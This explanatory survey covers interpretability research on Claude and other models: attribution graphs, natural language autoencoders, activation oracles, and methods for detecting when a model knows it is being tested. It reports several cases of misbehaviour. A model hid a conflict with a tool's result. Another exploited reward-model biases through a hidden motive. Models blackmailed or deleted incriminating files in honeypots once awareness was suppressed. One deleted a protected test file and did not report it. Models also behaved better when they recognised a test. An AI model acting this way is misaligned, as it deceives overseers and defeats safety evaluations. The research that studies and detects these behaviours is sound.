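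Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate and test graphs. In one demonstration there, which repeats the Dallas example, suppressing the "capital" step makes the model answer "Texas", as expected if that step turns the state into its capital. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple known mechanism* applies the method to a case where researchers already knew the mechanism, so they can check the graph against it.

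Other work has extended attribution graphs to models that process or generate images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes both images and text as input. The method still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) covers image generators. As two versions of FLUX.1 generated an image, the main influence moved from the part of the network that handles text to the part that handles the image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed a shift in the same direction.

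Some researchers are trying to reduce the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups similar features into supernodes automatically. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) makes an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, measures the graph's structure and trains a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step is correct. This way, a person doesn't have to interpret each graph. Like a probe, the classifier can predict mistakes without showing what caused them.

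## Describing activations in sentences with natural language autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce results that researchers still have to put into words. Another approach is to give an activation to a language model that describes it in ordinary sentences. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic developed this idea into the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which learns to write such descriptions without examples of correct ones.

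### Asking a model about an activation

Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed an early method, Patchscopes, in 2024. A researcher takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run, on a prompt that asks for an explanation. For example, an activation from a text about Paris could replace "X" in the prompt "X is best described as", and the model would then complete the sentence. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that Patchscopes needs no training.

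An untrained model can misread the inserted activation, though. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) inserted activations from a later layer in place of token embeddings, and the untrained model wrote nonsense.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Each training example combines an activation with a question whose answer the researchers already know. For instance, if they instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, they know the right answer to "What will the assistant discuss?" *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work in which oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model, even though the secrets appeared nowhere in the conversation.

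Oracles are trained on questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn. Researchers can easily label facts about a text, but not whether a model intends to deceive someone, so an oracle has to generalise from easy questions to important ones that are hard to label. The question can also hint at the answer. If a researcher asks whether the model believes the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer without using the activation.

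The post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle given the activations just before a model's answer could hardly predict whether the model would choose A or B (an AUROC of 0.55). On arithmetic problems, the oracle gave answers unrelated to the problem. It did better at predicting neighbouring tokens in a model's written reasoning, where it beat a language model given the same text. The post attributes the failures mainly to how researchers currently train oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%.

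### From activation to text and back

An NLA replaces known answers with a different test, which is whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. It consists of two language models:

- The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, whose embedding the researchers replace with h.
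- The reconstructor reads only the explanation and predicts h.

Both start as copies of the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one h came from and adds a learned linear step after them.

The two models first went through a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and summarised the information a language model would need to predict the next token. The verbaliser learned to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learned to predict that activation from the summary.

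The researchers then trained both models together to minimise

error = average of ‖h − reconstruction‖²

Each step of this training works as follows:

1. Collect a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbaliser write explanations of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation back into an activation, and measure the error.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to bring its predictions closer to the real activations.
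5. Adjust the verbaliser's weights to make explanations with low errors more likely.

The last step uses reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass back through a choice between separate words. If one explanation of an activation leads to an error of 0.1 and another to an error of 0.3, training makes wording like the first explanation's more likely. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser close to its state after the warm-up, which helps its text stay readable.

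Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. For example, an error of 0.15 and an average squared distance of 0.5 give a fraction of 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The reported fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

### Russian replies to English prompts

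Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about sitting up at night with a glass of vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations of activations at tokens before "vodka" already referred to a Russian speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

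The researchers examined five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found matching examples.

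An activation oracle would have been less useful here, because nobody would have thought to ask it whether the user was secretly Russian. The discovery of the faulty data is also independent evidence for the NLA's explanations.

### A rigged calculation

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report tool results accurately.

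According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that answer. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy with the tool's result at that point and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model relied on its earlier answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 at the original problem influenced the final answer more strongly than a feature for 92 at the tool's result. The graph doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive.

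### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line of a couplet about a carrot. On Opus 4.6, the NLA's explanation of the same line break also mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan affected the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and computed

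steering vector = reconstruction of edited text − reconstruction of original text

Suppose the real activation is (3, 1), and the reconstructions are (2, 1) for the original text and (2, 4) for the edited one. Both reconstructions have the same error in the first number, so it cancels in their difference, (0, 3).

With this vector added at the line break, the model's second line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to one ending in "a ferocious mouse". The intervention succeeded about half the time. Other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme. The same replacement did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

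The edited text contains "mouse", so the vector might make that word more likely everywhere, whether or not the model had a plan. A further experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of a token at the end of the formula and added the resulting vector there. Odd answers became more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit therefore seems to have changed how the model represented the rule. However, the model's behaviour in this experiment depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

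### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA could help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden motive, like that of Marks and colleagues' model, was to exploit supposed biases in reward models. It had learned about 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, from documents about a fictional Oxford study, and had learned to exploit 47 of them through further training.

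The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won only if it showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

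Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Agents that used them found latents for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the habits. The NLA was good at identifying this idea, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents discovered.

The result depends heavily on what else the auditor can see. When agents could search the texts from the model's first stage of training, they usually found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. The independent commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* therefore argues that Anthropic's headline comparison overstates the method's benefit. Anthropic responds that incriminating training data may be very rare in practice, or may not exist.

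The researchers also knew which layer to train the NLA on, because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a later layer produced descriptions of particular biases but not of the underlying motive. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have this guidance, and even with it the agents failed in at least 85% of runs.

### False details and reliable themes

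NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read. One explanation of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text.

The explanations' claims about a passage's general theme were correct more often than their claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation correctly identified records of the Joseon dynasty but named a source that was not in the passage. Most other false claims were also related to the passage's subject.

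The researchers also compared explanations of the last ten tokens in a text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more often correct than claims appearing at only one. They therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once. A repeated claim can still be wrong, because a verbaliser could produce the same error from several similar activations.

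Another way to check a claim is to delete it and see whether the reconstructor's output gets worse, as it should if the claim describes the activation correctly. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

All of these tests concern statements about the text, because a reader can check those. Claims that the model expects or suspects something are much harder to check and may have a different error rate. Their wording can also mislead. The researchers told Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" when it wrote the warm-up summaries, and the verbaliser kept much of the summaries' style, so an explanation that reads like an inner monologue is not evidence that the model has one.

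### Hidden codes and worsening prose

Since training rewards only reconstruction, the two models could develop a code that human readers wouldn't recognise. For example, a comma in a certain place might come to mean "Russian". In early runs without the warm-up, the output of some verbalisers degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in the finished NLAs by rewriting explanations in ways that kept their meaning but would disrupt a code. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The fraction of variance explained dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences caused a much larger drop, but compression also removes real information.

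Denamganaï tested an open NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and came to a similar conclusion. He measured how far rewriting the text moved the reconstruction, as a share of the distance to the reconstruction for an unrelated activation. A paraphrase by an outside model typically moved it by 2.1%, while shuffling the individual words moved it by 15.2%. About 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than 25%, and he could not predict which ones from the text.

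The writing quality of the explanations declined steadily throughout Anthropic's training of the autoencoders, because nothing in the reward favoured clear prose. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant even though reconstruction improved.

### Whether good reconstruction means a true explanation

A reconstructor can rebuild an activation well from a false explanation. Suppose a verbaliser writes "This text mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korean history, whether or not the king appears in it. The reconstructor can learn that this sentence means "Korean history" and rebuild the activation well, although the sentence is usually false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains sufficient information, not whether it is faithful.

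Denamganaï measured the gap between the two. He took an NLA's explanation of an activation and altered it, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in an explanation of a conversation about trademark rules. The reconstructor turned each version into an activation, and the version that produced the activation closer to the real one won the comparison.

| What the original explanation competed with | Comparisons it won |
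|---|---|
| Explanations of other activations | 100% |
| Versions with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% |
| Versions with one claim made false | 60% |

The explanations thus identified their activations very well but were poor at separating true claims from false ones. The 60% comes from 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50%. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation, so a single false word made hardly any difference.

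The test assumes that the original explanation is true. NLAs often invent details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result toward 50%. But the test compared each version with the real activation, which gave the NLA an advantage that no human reader has.

Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that supports the objection more directly. They warmed up one NLA on implausible explanations and another on ordinary ones. After full training, the two NLAs explained almost the same fraction of variance, 0.68 and 0.70. But a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the other's. Even the ordinary NLA had started at 21%, so reinforcement learning had made its claims less plausible. These figures depend on how strictly the judge defined "plausible", but they show that training for reconstruction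 alone does not make explanations more likely to be true.

Some of what an NLA reports may also just repeat information already in the text. Anurin, whom Denamganaï also cites, found that open NLAs mostly summarise the prompt. A summary can distinguish one conversation from another, so it can produce good reconstructions without revealing any information in the activations that is absent from the text.

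### Predicting what a model will do

If an explanation captures why a model did something, it should help a reader predict when the model would act differently. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that occurred without special training. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function for random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

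Claude Opus 4.8 then received such transcripts, each with a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature the edit changed, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the text stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

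This is compatible with the auditing result, because the agents in that benchmark were looking for a motive that the model's responses did not reveal, whereas a capable reader can often work out the effect of an edit from the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that success on models with implanted behaviours will carry over to ordinary models.

### Training for accuracy as well as reconstruction

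Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rebuilt the method on the open model Qwen3-8B. Mossing also worked on the original NLA, so this is not a fully independent replication. They found that an NLA can reveal information that a model has but doesn't report. Qwen guessed the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from NLA explanations than from the texts, under almost all of 32 wordings of the question. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the texts alone, so a stronger model could get the information without an NLA.

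Scores on all the tests improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used on maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser replaces these details with others that contribute more to reconstruction.

The researchers also tried to reduce false claims by having Opus 4.8 check explanations during training and reward accurate ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbaliser became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at two other universities, while the NLA trained with the reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". Adding the reward for just the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail,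 although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations and describing only the average. This made it easier to detect that Qwen had fabricated a result, because signs of the fabrication ran through the whole invented passage, but harder to recover a secret word that showed up mainly at one token. An auditor who uses averages to reduce computation may therefore miss brief signals like the one that led to the hidden motive in Anthropic's benchmark, where the explanations that revealed the motive appeared most often at the single token that introduces the assistant's reply.

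## Several methods on whether a model knows it is being tested

Anthropic has used NLAs in its audits of new models to look for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, which would make it look safer than it is. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku's output often included statements that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation, according to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model),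 as quoted by Willison.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, calls awareness of being tested *verbalised* if the model's answer or written reasoning mentions an evaluation. Awareness is *latent* if methods that read activations suggest it, and *unverbalised* if it is latent but the model doesn't mention it.

Researchers can count verbalised awareness by reading transcripts, but they have no ground truth for unverbalised awareness. Asking the model afterwards doesn't provide it because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the question may alert the model to clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie. Researchers therefore change the model or the test in ways that should affect awareness, check whether their measurements change, and compare results across methods.

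### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment with 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten came from sparse autoencoder latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these latents had become more active on misalignment tests as training went on. Each of the remaining four directions was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario."

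The researchers steered the model away from each of the 14 directions at every token. They used 100 honeypots, invented situations in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention a test significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of the honeypots.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE latents at the same strength. This reduced verbalised awareness less and caused no misbehaviour, so the effect isn't just a result of intervening at that strength. The control matches the SAE latents more closely than it matches the four prompt differences, whose lengths varied.

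In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried the same idea with the Jacobian lens. They used six versions of a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They removed the middle-layer lens vectors for 28 tokens, including "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark", and ran each version 30 times with the vectors and 30 times without. Removing the vectors reduced verbalised awareness from 71% to 3% and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180.

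| Test of Sonnet 4.5 | Mentioned a test, unaltered | Misbehaved, unaltered | Misbehaved, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackmail (Jacobian lens) | 71% | 0% | 7% |

The first three rows come from the system card. The blackmail result comes from comparing the altered model only with the unaltered one, so general disruption is harder to rule out than it is for the honeypot results.

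Suppression never made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests. In the blackmail scenario, the altered model still refused in most runs, saying that blackmail is wrong. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain only part of the model's good behaviour, although the model could still have recognised some tests through directions that were not suppressed. In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, suppressing almost any of the directions reduced verbalised awareness to zero, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

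### What suppression might be changing

In one honeypot, the model learns that a compliance scan could expose its misconduct, and that it can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unaltered Sonnet 4.5 refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the difference between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation with a user", it deleted the files. This suggests that unverbalised awareness contributed to the refusal. But the altered model didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, which is unusual for this model, so the steering may have just impaired its reasoning.

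The directions could also mix awareness with ethics, just as a difference of means can mix harmfulness with refusal. Suppressing such a direction could cause misbehaviour even if awareness has no effect. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad behaviour. But the Mythos Preview card reports that strongly amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made that model refuse to search for passwords and other credentials, apparently because the latent also represents a negative judgement of such code. A latent for "fake or suspicious content" might likewise encode a warning, and suppressing it would then make the model less cautious whether or not it recognised a test.

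If awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour, the Sonnet 4.5 card suggests that this could simply be because recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. The improvement does not necessarily mean that the model is hiding anything.

The researchers also checked whether the four latents that had grown more active during training predicted behaviour without steering. They had the earlier version of the model respond ten times to each of the 100 honeypots, because the final version mentioned a test too often to leave enough responses that did not. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Using the prompt alone, the latents also weakly predicted whether the model would mention a test. They therefore explain only a small part of why the model's behaviour varies between responses.

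### NLA explanations on Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, they did the following:

1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls.
2. Generate an NLA explanation of the activation at each token.
3. Have a language model judge whether each explanation indicates that the model recognises a test.
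4. Count the whole transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 explanations does.

Two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand, and the language model's labels matched theirs on 97%. This shows that the language model applied their definition well, but not that the explanations were true.

In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test in its reasoning, but the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports signs of awareness 16% of the time on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% on real conversations from claude.ai.

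Because one explanation out of 50 is enough, rare errors can add up. If the NLA and the judge wrongly flag a token with probability p, and errors at different tokens are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

For p = 0.1%, this is already about 4.9%. The researchers estimated the actual error rate from transcripts of ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged 2 of 50, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%.

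Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether the measurement responds to three changes that should affect awareness:

- **Tests and ordinary use.** Awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, the model never mentioned a test.
- **Steering.** The researchers added or subtracted a vector for being tested, at 0.1 times the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
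- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just made. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

The steering result is the weakest of the three as evidence about the model's beliefs. If the activations still contain the added vector when the NLA reads them, the NLA may only be describing that vector.

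The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did. The passage that mentions a test is often a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If it makes up 1% of the tokens, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of it. Sampling accounts for only part of the problem, because even explanations of tokens right next to such passages did not show awareness. The researchers therefore use the rates only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

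### A probe and an NLA on Claude Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied an NLA at the colon after "Assistant", just before each of the model's turns. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model creates scenarios and plays the user. The researchers first removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, usually unverbalised. In 465 transcripts of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed awareness. Unverbalised awareness was unusually common in certain audit scenarios, such as those where the model faces shutdown, but the model's alignment scores on these scenarios were not obviously different from its scores on others.

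Anthropic also built a linear probe from the difference in mean activations between prompts that called a situation a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. It found the probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the NLA's results. The researchers were more confident in cases that both methods flagged. In one, a user asked the model to help buy enriched uranium on a darknet marketplace, and the model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation. The NLA's explanations described a safety evaluation, and the probe's score was in the top 5%.

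Selecting cases where two noisy methods agree reduces false alarms, but it can't show how often either method is right. If two methods each flag 5% of turns independently and at random, they will both flag about 0.25% of turns, or 25 out of 10,000, enough to supply several convincing examples.

SAE latents and the NLA also gave different results on a related question, whether the model was thinking about how its work would be graded. In one training task, Mythos Preview deleted a file of tests that it had been told not to modify, and it did not report the deletion. NLA explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens. The SAE showed latents for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the NLA here because the theme came up so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn such a latent. The task instructions mentioned a reward, so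 the NLA could partly have been repeating the prompt. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

The suppression experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview. The researchers built three vectors from pairs of prompts: one for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. They built control vectors the same way from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These are a stricter control than random directions because they also represent a real difference between sentences.

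Suppressing the awareness vectors lowered verbalised awareness and moderately increased misbehaviour, while the control vectors had smaller or no significant effects. Cooperation with users' harmful requests increased the most. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Anthropic says the overall result is in line with earlier models. Even with awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

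### Comparing the Jacobian lens with the NLA

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to score evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

They averaged this over the middle layers. The unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar", correct for anything that raises the scores of all words.

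They then compared the score with the NLA's results. The NLA flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, each at the start of one of the model's turns in an audit. The lens score separated these from a sample of 594 unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. The two methods clearly agree, but not closely enough for the lens to replace the NLA as a detector. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, the lens would flag over 900 positions that the NLA did not, nearly five times as many as the NLA flagged in total.

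The lens also passed the three checks used for the NLA. Its score rose and fell with steering on all six evaluations, and more realistic prompts lowered the average on all eleven, significantly on eight. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary use of Claude Code. The two methods gave different results on the blackmail test. It was among the highest-scoring evaluations for the lens, but the NLA had measured less awareness there than the model stated.

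This agreement makes it less likely that the NLA's signs of awareness are fabricated, since the lens can't generate a story. The confirmation is only partly independent, because both methods read the same model's activations and the checks used the same evaluations and steering.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The published rates differ widely, partly because the researchers counted different things:

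| Model and what the NLA counted | In tests | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, transcripts with at least one of 50 tokens flagged | 16% (destructive coding), 26% (SWE-bench Verified) | 4% (Claude Code), under 1% (claude.ai) |
| Opus 4.6, starts of turns in audits | 0.2% | – |
| Mythos Preview, turns in audits, including verbalised awareness | 7.6% | 0.3% (Claude Code) |
| Mythos Preview, separate conversations in audits | 29% | – |

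The two figures for Mythos Preview in tests come from the same audits. The rate is higher for whole conversations because a conversation counts if even one turn shows unverbalised awareness. It would be higher still for full investigations, most of which contained some latent awareness. Some of this awareness comes from debriefs in which the auditor talks openly about evaluation.

Mythos Preview's rate per turn is 38 times that of Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean it was 38 times as aware. The figure for Mythos Preview includes verbalised awareness, and the scenarios and filtering rules may also have differed. Comparisons within one study, such as 7.6% in audits against 0.3% in ordinary use, are more reliable. But Anthropic notes that even there, false alarms could be more common in high-stakes conversations, which are frequent in audits but rare in ordinary coding.

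Later system cards still report high evaluation awareness. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model verbalises this awareness significantly more than earlier models did. It also reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, which the model does not always verbalise.

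### Recognising the look of a test

All these methods might detect that a text looks like a test, even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested. An exam question that a student pastes into a chat looks like a benchmark question, even though the student wants an answer. The researchers' definition of awareness for the NLA allows this confusion, because it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness. The lens score uses the words "fictional" and "simulation", which could also score high when a user asks for help with a novel.

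Gurnee and colleagues studied an SAE latent that was most active on technical passages, on topics such as a measurement of the Hubble constant, but that the Jacobian lens associated with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The latent was also active on hoaxes, April Fools' science papers and the blackmail prompt. When they suppressed it, the number of responses that called the blackmail scenario a test fell from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50. A general detector of fake content therefore seems to help the model recognise a test.

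The three checks can't show whether a method detects the model's belief that it is being tested or only the appearance of the prompt. Rewriting a prompt to be more realistic changes both its appearance and what the model is likely to believe, and benchmarks differ from real conversations in both ways too. A better experiment would separate the two, for example by giving the model test-like questions with convincing evidence that they come from a real user. If the measured awareness stayed high, the method would be responding to appearance.

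If artificial-looking scenarios make a model behave better, tests built from them will overstate its safety, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. For a developer, that change in behaviour may matter more than its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If the model responds only to appearance, more realistic prompts should be enough, whereas a model that reasons about who might be testing it could still recognise a realistic test from other clues.

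### Evidence from outside Anthropic

All the rates above come from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Zvi's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives an outside reading of that model's system card. He argues that awareness is not the main reason for the model's better results, because the model also improved in situations that could occur identically in real use, where it could not know it was being tested. He still thinks awareness had some effect in many of the tests, including some where the card does not mention it. His argument relies on the model's behaviour rather than on any method for reading activations.

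Independent researchers can make the problem easier by training a model whose behaviour in tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project at MATS, an AI safety research programme, that trained several models to act differently when evaluated. Researchers can then check whether suppressing such a model's awareness of being tested brings back the behaviour it was trained to show outside tests. Success would show that the method can work, but, as with other implanted behaviours, it might not work on ordinary models.
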